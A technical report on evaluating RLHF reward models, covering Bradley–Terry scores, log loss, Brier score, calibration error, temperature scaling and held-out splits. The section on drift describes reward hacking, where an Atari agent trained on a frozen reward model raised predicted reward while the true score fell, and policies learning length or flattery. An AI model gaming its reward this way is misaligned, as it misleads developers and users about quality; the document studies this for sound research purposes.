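# Evaluating reward models: held-out log loss, calibration and performance on responses from newer policies

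## What a reward model predicts and why new policies test it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The score estimates how much people would like the response or whether it is correct, which developers would otherwise need a person or an answer key to determine. Developers use these scores after pre-training, when they turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. This stage uses far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses.

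At this stage the policy learns only through the reward model's score, so an error in the score can become a consistent error in the policy's responses. These errors are hard to test for because the policy changes as it trains. Training on the score can make responses near the end of a run quite different from those that developers used to fit the reward model.

### From human comparisons to a score

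Suppose the prompt is "Why didn't my bread dough rise?" and a policy produces two responses. Response A uses four sentences to name stale yeast and a cold kitchen as the likely causes and explain how to test the yeast in warm water. Response B is a page long, with headings and ten possible causes. One of the causes is false, and leads the response to recommend extra salt to feed the yeast. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two responses and the mark form a preference pair.

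A preference label records only which response the annotator preferred. Some annotation schemes also record how much better that response is, but Lambert's *Reward Modeling* explains that the most common practice is to discard this information. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so if a tester splits them between training and test data, the test data is not really held out.

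To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add one small layer that reads its internal state at the last token of the response and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

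The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the score gap. If A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 0.75. Fitting adjusts the network to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the labels that occurred. Because annotators disagree, the ideal gap is finite. If three annotators in four would pick A, this average is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The gap therefore estimates how annotators would split, even though none of them reported how strong their preference was.

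The formula makes a fairly strong assumption about people. It gives each response a single strength, so gaps add up. If A beats B by 1.1 and B beats C by 1.1, then A must beat C by 2.2, which means winning 90 per cent of the time. Real annotators can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and averaging two groups with opposite tastes can produce a gap near zero that describes neither group. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

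### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Since only the gaps between scores matter, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Multiplying the scores by a positive number other than 1 keeps every ranking the same but changes every predicted probability except 50 per cent.

| Change to the scores | Score of A | Score of B | Score gap | Probability that A wins |
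|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Add 100 | 101.3 | 100.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Multiply by 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Multiply by ½ | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because the training pairs never compare a response about bread with a response about tax. A score of 1.3 on the bread question and 0.9 on a tax question is therefore no evidence that the bread answer is better. Putting a single score through the logistic function does not turn it into a probability either. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried this with an open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and got 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. Such a mismatch can arise because the pairwise fit does not tie the zero point of the scale to correctness.

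People who train policies often rescale the scores because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reset their reward model's output every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Rescaling keeps the ranking the same, but anyone who wants probabilities from the scores has to undo it first.

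### How the score trains a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy produces *n* responses to the bread question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change which response the user sees.

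Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, and Agnihotri and Kapoor give a small, complete example of the process. At each step the policy answers 32 prompts, eight times each. A reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm subtracts from each score the average for its group of eight. It then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. After 100 steps the reward model has scored 25,600 responses. Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, but in this example doubling the scores doubles how strongly the algorithm pushes each response's probability up or down. Other versions of the algorithm also divide by the spread of scores within the group, which cancels the scale too.

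Most such recipes include a penalty for moving too far from the policy $\pi_0$ at the start of training. The full objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much more probable the current policy makes its own responses than the starting policy did, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. Take only the length of the answers: if the starting policy writes short and long answers equally often and the trained one writes long answers nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution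 too. When single responses are rare and scores do not tie, its divergence from the original policy comes to roughly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 16 draws give 1.8 nats and 256 draws only 4.5. Reinforcement learning can go a good deal further.

KL divergence is a convenient measure of drift because developers can estimate it from the two policies' probabilities, without human labels. But it is crude, because a policy that has become terser and one that has learned to flatter can have the same divergence. The reward model's training pairs may also come from other language models rather than from the usual starting point, $\pi_0$.

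### Why the answers drift towards the errors

Responses are on-policy when they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. A preference pair that was on-policy when the annotator read it becomes off-policy as the policy's weights change, so results on a fixed set of held-out pairs become less and less informative about the responses the reward model is scoring now.

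Any learned model may do badly on unfamiliar inputs. The problem is worse for reward models because training selects the new inputs by their scores. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of the top-scoring responses' lead over the mean is error. In the bread example, annotators may have preferred somewhat longer answers when the extra length contained useful advice. A reward model that learned to treat length as a sign of quality would do well on the original pairs, but would then reward the policy for writing pages that list ten causes, which were rare in those pairs.

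*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrated the danger with a result from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, who fitted a reward model to comparisons between clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that knew the true game score made the comparisons, and the agent (the game-playing counterpart of a policy) never received that score. The method mostly worked while the agent and reward model trained together, with fresh comparisons of the agent's latest play. The experimenters then took the finished reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

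Training with a finished reward model did not make the new agent significantly better in any of the nine games, and the agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training, the frozen model's predicted reward rose while the actual game score plummeted. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and no new comparisons were coming in to correct the error.

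Ibarz and colleagues generated the labels for these runs from the game score, so annotator confusion cannot explain the failure. The reward model had not simply failed to learn, either. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model fitted to these generated comparisons tracked the true score well on play from the agent that had trained alongside it, so it would presumably have passed a test on that play. When the reward model kept receiving new comparisons, the experimenters saw only temporary dips of this kind, because labels could mark an exploit as bad once it became common. This example is old and small. Most of the work used at most 6,800 comparisons per run, with a simple image network, and each published curve comes from one run. The experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens to language models.

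### What does the scoring in 2026

Scalar Bradley–Terry reward models remain the default, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor. Two related types of model are used for problems with a right answer. An outcome reward model learns from individual responses labeled correct or incorrect, without needing pairs, and predicts the probability that a response is correct. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning.

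The main alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that reads one response, or two side by side, and writes a verdict, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Lambert notes that such judges have tended to score below trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek nonetheless replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model and rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. Rule-based checks and test cases still suffice for tasks that are easy to verify. The policy network itself serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge together. DeepSeek says it chose this design because it needs few human annotations and brings the model's reasoning into the scoring. Because the judge changes whenever the policy does, a test result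 applies only to the checkpoint tested.

According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Moonshot AI bases the rewards for its Kimi models on comparisons between responses. Kimi K2's reward comes from the model's own pairwise critiques under a rubric, while for Kimi K3 an agentic judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way contests. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the systems whose reports suggest rubric-like criteria in training, and adds that developers often document these practices only in part. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no statement in the DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi reports on whether the judges' scores are calibrated, that is, whether they match observed frequencies.

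### Ranking, probability and a change of policy

A tester can check whether any reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, giving the preferred response the higher score. The tester can also check whether the model's probabilities are right. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 75 per cent chance of being preferred, that response should win about three times in four. Repeating both checks on responses from a newer policy shows whether the results still hold.

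Doing well at one of these guarantees little about the others. Multiplying a good reward model's scores by ten leaves its ranking unchanged but turns the 75 per cent for response A into 99.998. A model that returns 50 per cent for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the two responses is random, but it can't rank them. How much each failure matters depends on the use. Best-of-n sampling can still work when the probabilities are wrong, but a developer who wants to discard every response with less than an even chance of being correct needs accurate probabilities.

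A change of policy can also make a scorer's probabilities less accurate while leaving its ranking of answers mostly intact. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their own scorer on four other language models' answers to problems of mixed difficulty, then used it to train a small policy on mathematics problems that the policy mostly failed. The scorer still separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17 per cent were.

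## What log loss, the Brier score and calibration error measure

Agnihotri and Kapoor's scorer kept most of its ranking accuracy while its probabilities became inaccurate, so no single metric could have described its performance. People who test reward models mostly use four metrics. Pair accuracy depends only on the ranking, and expected calibration error (ECE) depends only on how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. Log loss and the Brier score depend on both.

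A simple test set makes the four measures easy to compare. It contains many pairs, and in every pair three in four judgements favour response A over response B. Three reward models all score A higher than B, by 1.10, 2 and 4 respectively. The logistic function turns those gaps into probabilities of 0.75, 0.88 and 0.98 that A wins, so only the first model's probability matches the share of judgements that favour A.

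### The four formulas

For held-out pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the response that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. With $n$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[\Delta_i>0],\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\sigma(\Delta_i),\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)^2$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks the same way as the annotator. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, calls this the win rate, though that term usually means how often one policy's answers beat another's. It counts ties as errors, so a model that gave every response the same score would have an accuracy of zero rather than 50 per cent.

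Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model by minimising log loss, and held-out log loss is the same measure computed on pairs not used in the fit. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each response in a pair has a log loss of log 2, or 0.693. The Brier score uses squared error instead of the logarithm, and the same model scores 0.25. Some software adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every Brier score, and some software reports log loss in bits, which makes this model's log loss 1.

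ECE needs an extra step. The tester sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in }B_m-\text{average prediction in }B_m\,\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number across all bins. The tester must choose the event before looking at the label, for example "the annotator prefers the response in first position".

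The model with gaps of 2 gives A a probability of 0.881. Its log loss is −log 0.881, or 0.127, when the annotator picks A, and −log 0.119, or 2.127, when the annotator picks B. The annotator picks A three quarters of the time, so the average log loss is 0.627. Weighting the squared errors, 0.119² and 0.881², the same way gives a Brier score of 0.205. All the model's predictions for A fall in one bin, where the average prediction is 0.881 and the observed frequency is 0.75, so its ECE is 0.131.

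| Score gap | Probability for A | Pair accuracy | Log loss | Log loss above the minimum | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.750 | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 75% | 0.627 | 0.065 | 0.205 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 75% | 1.018 | 0.456 | 0.241 | 0.232 |
| Coin flip | 0.500 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0 |

All three reward models have an accuracy of 75 per cent, the highest any model could average, because a quarter of the judgements go against the majority. The models differ in the other columns. The model with gaps of 4 has a worse log loss than predicting 50 per cent every time, even though it always picks the more popular response.

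### Why honest probabilities score best

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability and the outcome that followed. In this report, lower scores are better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. A rule is strictly proper if every other probability gives a higher expected score. According to Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s thought of scores as a reward system that would induce human experts to give their real probabilities.

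Many reasonable-looking measures are not proper. One is the absolute error, the distance between the predicted probability and the 0 or 1 outcome. In the example, the honest prediction of 0.75 is off by 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 once in four, for an average of 0.375. A prediction of 1 is exactly right three times in four and off by 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. A tester using absolute error would therefore choose the most overconfident model available. Squaring the error removes this incentive, because the occasional large miss then raises the average by more than the small gains lower it.

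Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the judges' actual split. If a fraction $q$ of judges prefer A and the model scores A above B by $z$, the model's predicted probability for A is $\sigma(z)$. The expected loss then changes at the rate $\sigma(z)-q$ as the gap $z$ grows, which is zero only when $\sigma(z)=q$. If 75% of judges prefer A and the gap is 4, the rate is 0.982 − 0.75 = 0.232, so a smaller gap would lower the loss.

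### The part of the loss that comes from the judges

A perfect reward model still has a log loss of 0.562 in the example. To see where this comes from, write $p$ for the model's probability that A wins. The expected log loss on the pair is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. Adding and subtracting the same expression with $q$ inside the logarithms splits it in two:

$$\underbrace{-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)}_{\text{entropy of the labels, }H(q)}\;+\;\underbrace{q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

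The entropy depends only on how divided the judges are. The rest of the expected log loss is the KL divergence, which is also used to measure a policy's drift from its starting point. Here it compares two probabilities of a single event. The divergence is minus the average of log(*p*/*q*) and log((1−*p*)/(1−*q*)), weighted by *q* and 1−*q*. Because the logarithm is concave, that average cannot exceed log(*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when *p* = *q*. Bröcker shows that for any strictly proper score and any finite set of outcomes, the expected score is an entropy plus a divergence.

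For the Brier score the algebra is shorter:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ corresponds to the entropy. At *q* = 0.75 it is 0.1875, which is the perfect model's Brier score. The model with gaps of 4 has a Brier score that is higher by 0.232², or 0.054.

Comparing log losses on two sets of pairs requires knowing how divided the judges were on each. The model with gaps of 1.10 was perfect on the original pairs. On a new set where 95 per cent of judgements favour A, it still predicts 0.75, which is now badly underconfident, yet its log loss falls from 0.562 to 0.343 because the new pairs are easier to predict. A perfect model would score 0.199 on them, so the model's own error now adds 0.144 to the loss, having added nothing before. Two models tested on the same pairs with the same labels can be compared directly, since the entropy is the same for both and cancels when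 one loss is subtracted from the other.

Estimating the minimum takes more than one judgement per pair. If two annotators from the same pool judge a pair independently, they disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the lowest attainable Brier score is half the average disagreement rate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work that found 73 per cent agreement between annotators on general instructions. If those judgements were independent, a perfect reward model's Brier score on such data would be 0.135. The minimum log loss also depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs. It would be about 0.44 if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and about 0.37 if they split evenly on just over half the pairs and were unanimous on the rest. A tester with only an agreement rate can therefore estimate a range for the minimum log loss, which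 is a much better baseline than zero.

"Perfect" here also means perfect given the model's inputs. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes this explicit by adding a variable hidden from the predictor. Suppose three quarters of annotators always prefer the shorter response, A, and the rest always prefer the longer one, B. A model given only the prompt and the two responses still has a minimum loss of 0.562, but one also given the annotator's identity could predict every label and reduce the loss to zero.

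### Pairs that divide the judges unequally

A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing pairs on which the judges largely agree from pairs on which they are divided. So far, every pair has divided the judges in the same way. Suppose instead that A receives 95 per cent of judgements in half the pairs and 55 per cent in the other half. The average is still 75 per cent, so a model that predicts 0.75 for every pair remains perfectly calibrated. Another model predicts 0.95 for the pairs in the first half and 0.55 for the rest. Both models have an accuracy of 75 per cent and an ECE of zero, but the log loss is 0.562 for the first model and 0.443 for the second.

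Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a decomposition that accounts for the difference. Let $S$ be the prediction, $C$ the frequency of the event among all pairs that receive that prediction, and $Q$ the true split for the individual pair. Then

$$\text{expected log loss}=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,S)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,C)\big]+\mathbb E\big[H(Q)\big]$$

$$\text{expected Brier score}=\mathbb E\big[(S-C)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(C-Q)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[Q(1-Q)\big]$$

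In each line, the first term is miscalibration. The second, called grouping, is the loss from giving the same prediction to pairs that should get different ones. The last is disagreement among the judges. On the mixed pairs, the model with gaps of 4 everywhere again has a log loss of 1.018, made up of 0.456 for miscalibration, 0.119 for grouping and 0.443 for disagreement among the judges.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes an older convention that divides the loss into calibration loss and refinement loss, and counts both grouping and disagreement as refinement loss. Testers often can't divide it further, because separating grouping from disagreement requires the true split among judges for each pair, which preference datasets with one label per pair don't contain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a high-capacity reference model to estimate that split, but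 the result then depends on how good the reference model is. A high loss with a low ECE may mean that the reward model misses distinctions the judges see, or that the judges are divided.

### What a confident error costs

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the response that the annotator preferred. The log loss on that pair is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. At a probability of 0.001, the log loss rises to 6.9, while the Brier score rises only to 0.998. Log loss has no upper limit, and on a confident mistake it roughly equals the gap between the two responses' scores. One mislabelled pair with a gap of 20 therefore adds 0.02 to the average over a thousand pairs.

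In the example, the expected log loss rises by about 0.25 for each extra unit of gap once the gap is large. It passes 0.693, the log loss from always predicting 0.5, when the model's predicted probability for A is about 0.92. The Brier score levels off at 0.25, so a model that always gives A a probability of 1 gets the same Brier score as one that always predicts 0.5.

Large gaps also make the measured log loss noisier. The losses for the two possible labels differ by the score gap, so with a thousand independent judgements the standard error is about 0.015 for the model with gaps of 1.10 and 0.055 for the one with gaps of 4. I would not rely on either the log loss or the Brier score alone, because a few annotation errors can account for most of the log loss, while the Brier score barely changes between predicted probabilities of 99 and 99.99 per cent.

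The difference matters even more when a score becomes part of a training reward. Damani and colleagues train language models to give an answer together with a confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* honestly, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward. With log loss in place of the Brier score, the expected reward is *p* minus the entropy. An answer with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 if the model reports its confidence honestly. A wrong answer with a reported confidence of zero gets 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that any proper score with a suitable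 bound avoids this.

Log loss is, however, better than the Brier score for fitting a reward model, where the responses are already fixed. At a gap of 4 in the example, the slope of the log loss is 0.232, but the slope of the Brier score is only 0.008, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. Gradient descent on the Brier score would therefore correct the overconfidence very slowly.

### Correcting the scale of the gaps

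The model with gaps of 4 ranks every pair correctly, and its only error is that its probabilities are too high. Dividing its gaps by 3.64 keeps the ranking the same but turns each 4 into 1.10, which lowers the probability to 0.75, the log loss to 0.562 and the ECE to zero.

This is temperature scaling. The tester divides every gap by one number, the temperature *T*, and chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled pairs. Here the loss is lowest when σ(4/*T*) = 0.75, which gives *T* = 4/log 3 = 3.64. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence by moving the model's probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from 0.5. Anyone who also trains a policy on the rescaled scores has to divide the KL penalty's coefficient β by 3.64, or the penalty will weigh 3.64 times as much relative to the reward.

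Platt scaling fits a multiplier *a* and an offset *b*, so that the probability becomes σ(*a* × score + *b*). For pairs, the offset should be zero, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of 0.75 into 0.25 and any other offset breaks that symmetry. Platt scaling on pairs therefore reduces to temperature scaling. Single responses need the offset. For example, a temperature cannot correct the open reward model that gave a probability of 0.90 where only 0.47 of answers were correct, because dividing a positive score by any positive number leaves the probability above one half.

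More flexible maps are possible, such as isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never goes down. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that a map of this kind preserves the ranking, apart from possible ties. The drawback for pairs is that only multiplication by a constant keeps the gaps additive. After a curved correction, the gap from A to C may no longer equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, in which case the corrected probabilities can't be derived from a single score per response.

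Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term. On the mixed pairs, a model with a gap of 4 on every pair cannot distinguish 95 per cent pairs from 55 per cent pairs at any temperature, so its log loss cannot fall below 0.562. Multiplying the gaps of the model that does separate them by four raises its log loss from 0.443 to 0.660. This is worse than the loss of the model that assigns 0.75 to every pair, although the scaled model still separates the two kinds of pair. A tester who compared only the raw losses would discard the better model, so it makes sense to compare log losses both before and after fitting a temperature to each model.

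The pairs used to fit the temperature have to be separate from both the training pairs and the final test pairs. Training pairs are unsuitable because the model usually looks better calibrated on them than it is. All the pairs from one prompt should go into the same one of these three sets.

Accurate probabilities matter most when a decision depends on their values. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses process reward models to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, reaching a chance *C* of at least one success takes about log(1 − *C*)/log(1 − *p*) attempts. For a 95 per cent chance, a predicted *p* of 0.5 calls for five attempts. If the true *p* is 0.2, five attempts give only a 67 per cent chance, and fourteen are needed.

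Park and colleagues report that temperature scaling was inadequate for these models, so they fitted a new output layer instead. One likely reason is that the chance of finishing a half-written solution correctly depends on which language model continues it, and the reward model has no information about which model that is. For similar reasons, a temperature fitted on one policy's answers can leave the reward model poorly calibrated on another's.

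### Why each pair needs both orders

To compute ECE, we sort the model's probabilities into bins and compare them with the labels. The result is meaningless if every probability is for the preferred response, because every label is then 1. This mistake is easy to make because preference datasets usually store the preferred response first.

In the example, the perfect model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.75 in the three quarters of pairs where the annotator preferred A, and 0.25 in the quarter where the annotator preferred B. Every label is 1, so the observed frequency is 1 in both bins, and the calculation yields 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 for a model whose true calibration error is zero. For gaps of 2 and 4 it yields 0.310 and 0.259, which reverses the order of the three models and makes the most overconfident one look best. When all labels are 1, the formula equals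 one minus the average probability of the preferred response. This is the absolute error again, which rewards exaggerated probabilities.

Shen and colleagues point out that only a model that is completely certain and correct about every pair could score zero on this calculation. They therefore enter each pair twice, once with the preferred response first and the label 1, and once with it second and the label 0. A hundred pairs from the example become two hundred entries. In the hundred with A first, the perfect model predicts 0.75 and A wins 75 times. In the hundred with B first, it predicts 0.25 and B wins 25 times, so the ECE is zero, as it should be. *RewardUQ* uses the same procedure.

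An alternative is to bin the probability of whichever response the model favours and count how often the annotator agreed. Shen and colleagues note that this gives the same overall ECE, with all predictions between 0.5 and 1. Log loss and the Brier score don't need either adjustment, because swapping the responses and the label together leaves both scores unchanged. The extra entries add no information, so error bars should still be based on the number of pairs.

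### Why a low ECE can mean very little

When every pair appears in both orders, half the labels are 1. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair therefore has an ECE of zero on any preference dataset, as the coin flip does in the table. In any prediction task, a model that always predicts the overall frequency of the event also has an ECE of zero. Park and colleagues warn that measures based on bins can give good scores to models that collapse in this way, because all the predictions fall in one bin and match the average label there.

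A reward model's ECE can fall when its probabilities move towards 0.5, even if they don't all reach it. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in one training set, the reward model's probabilities moved towards 0.5 and its ECE fell by more than half, even though the labels were worse. Log loss and the Brier score both reveal a constant prediction of 0.5, because it scores 0.693 and 0.25 respectively, however easy the pairs are.

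Binning can hide calibration errors. If a model predicts 0.71 for pairs where the true frequency is 0.79, and 0.79 for equally many pairs where it is 0.71, the errors cancel in a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, and the ECE is zero. Small samples tend to raise the ECE. In a bin with 100 independent pairs and a true frequency of 0.75, the observed frequency will be off by about 0.035 on average by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model will show some error. Two ECE values are hard to compare unless the bins and the number of pairs are similar.

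They also have to refer to the same kind of choice. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for whole rankings as well as for pairs, and prove that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on rankings. In one example, all six orders of three responses are equally likely. A model gives a probability of one third to the order 1, 2, 3, one third to 3, 2, 1, and one twelfth to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then one half, which is correct, but the model gives response 2 a one-in-six chance of ranking first, when the true chance is one in three.

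A scalar reward model could not produce that distribution, but Thies and colleagues find that the general problem also affects the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. They also tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most tasks are to pick the best of four responses, and measured calibration on that choice. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. An ECE from such a test measures calibration in predicting the best of four responses, so it is not interchangeable with an ECE on pairs.

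## Results on held-out comparisons from the training data

Accuracy, log loss and ECE all depend on which pairs the tester keeps out of training. A reward model can score well on those pairs because it has learned what people tend to prefer or because they are close copies of training pairs, and the score alone doesn't show which. Depending on the split, the test may contain new questions, answers judged by new people, or answers written by new models.

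### Deciding what to hold out

Researchers usually split the comparisons by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt go into either the training set or the held-out set. This tests the reward model on new prompts, but with the same annotators and policies as in training.

Even a split by prompt can leak test answers into training if the tester treats each turn of a conversation as a separate prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, chatted with an early assistant from the AI developer Anthropic. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, so the prompt for the fourth contains the responses picked in the first three. If a tester assigned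 comparisons individually at random to training and test, some training prompts would contain the answers to test pairs. With 95 per cent of the data in training, a test comparison from a four-comparison conversation would have a 99.99 per cent chance of sharing that conversation with at least one training comparison. Assigning each whole conversation to either training or test removes the problem.

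A filter for identical prompts misses near-duplicates. Many users ask the same question in slightly different words, and a policy may answer them all in nearly the same way. A tester can compare embeddings (numerical summaries of the texts) and put close matches on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Public benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale, because their pairs can end up in the datasets that developers train on. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution over ratings, reports a second overall average that excludes the benchmark RewardBench because of known contamination.

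Splitting the data by annotator tests whether the reward model has learned preferences that other people share. This matters even for a large dataset, because a few people may have produced most of it. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data, so a random split mostly tests the model on the same people whose comparisons it was trained on.

Splitting the data by date, with the most recent pairs as the test set, comes closest to how developers use a reward model. But a drop in accuracy on the later pairs could have more than one cause. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, and the models behind the interface also changed.

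Splitting comparisons by source policy isolates the effect of changing the models, provided that the annotators and prompts stay similar. Anthropic's data came in three batches. The first had 86,000 comparisons of responses from the initial assistant, the second had 54,000 that involved best-of-n sampling (usually with 16 draws), and the third had 22,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Training on the first batch and testing on the third would show how well a reward model works on responses from newer policies. For most of their results on held-out pairs, Bai and colleagues instead pooled the first two batches, so the same models wrote the training and test responses.

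### How precise a held-out accuracy is

An accuracy of 75 per cent measured on 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 72.3 to 77.7 per cent.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. If the reward model misreads the question, it will probably get several of that prompt's pairs wrong together. With *m* pairs per prompt and a correlation ρ between the errors on two pairs from one prompt, the standard error grows by a factor of

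$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 250 conversations, four comparisons per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between comparisons from the same conversation, the standard error is 1.9 points, rather than the 1.4 points it would be if all comparisons were independent. The increase can be larger for rankings because ranking nine responses to a prompt yields 36 pairs. 1,000 pairs then come from only about 28 prompts, and even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

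Testers rarely know the correlation, but they can avoid estimating it by resampling prompts instead of pairs. The tester draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, takes every pair from each drawn prompt, and recomputes the accuracy. After a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the accuracies estimates the standard error. The same procedure works for log loss. To generalise to new annotators, the tester should resample annotators as well, though with 20 of them the estimate will be crude.

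When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, the tester should resample the per-pair differences in their results. If one model scores 75 per cent and the other 77 on 1,000 independent pairs, and they disagree on 100, the standard error of the two-point difference is 1.0 point. It would be 1.9 points if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs.

### Agreement with new annotators and with researchers

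For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the excluded annotators' preferences 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for annotators in the training groups. The drop of about three points suggests that the models had learned mostly shared preferences. But OpenAI had hired all the annotators for the same job, so the result is weaker evidence about people outside that pool.

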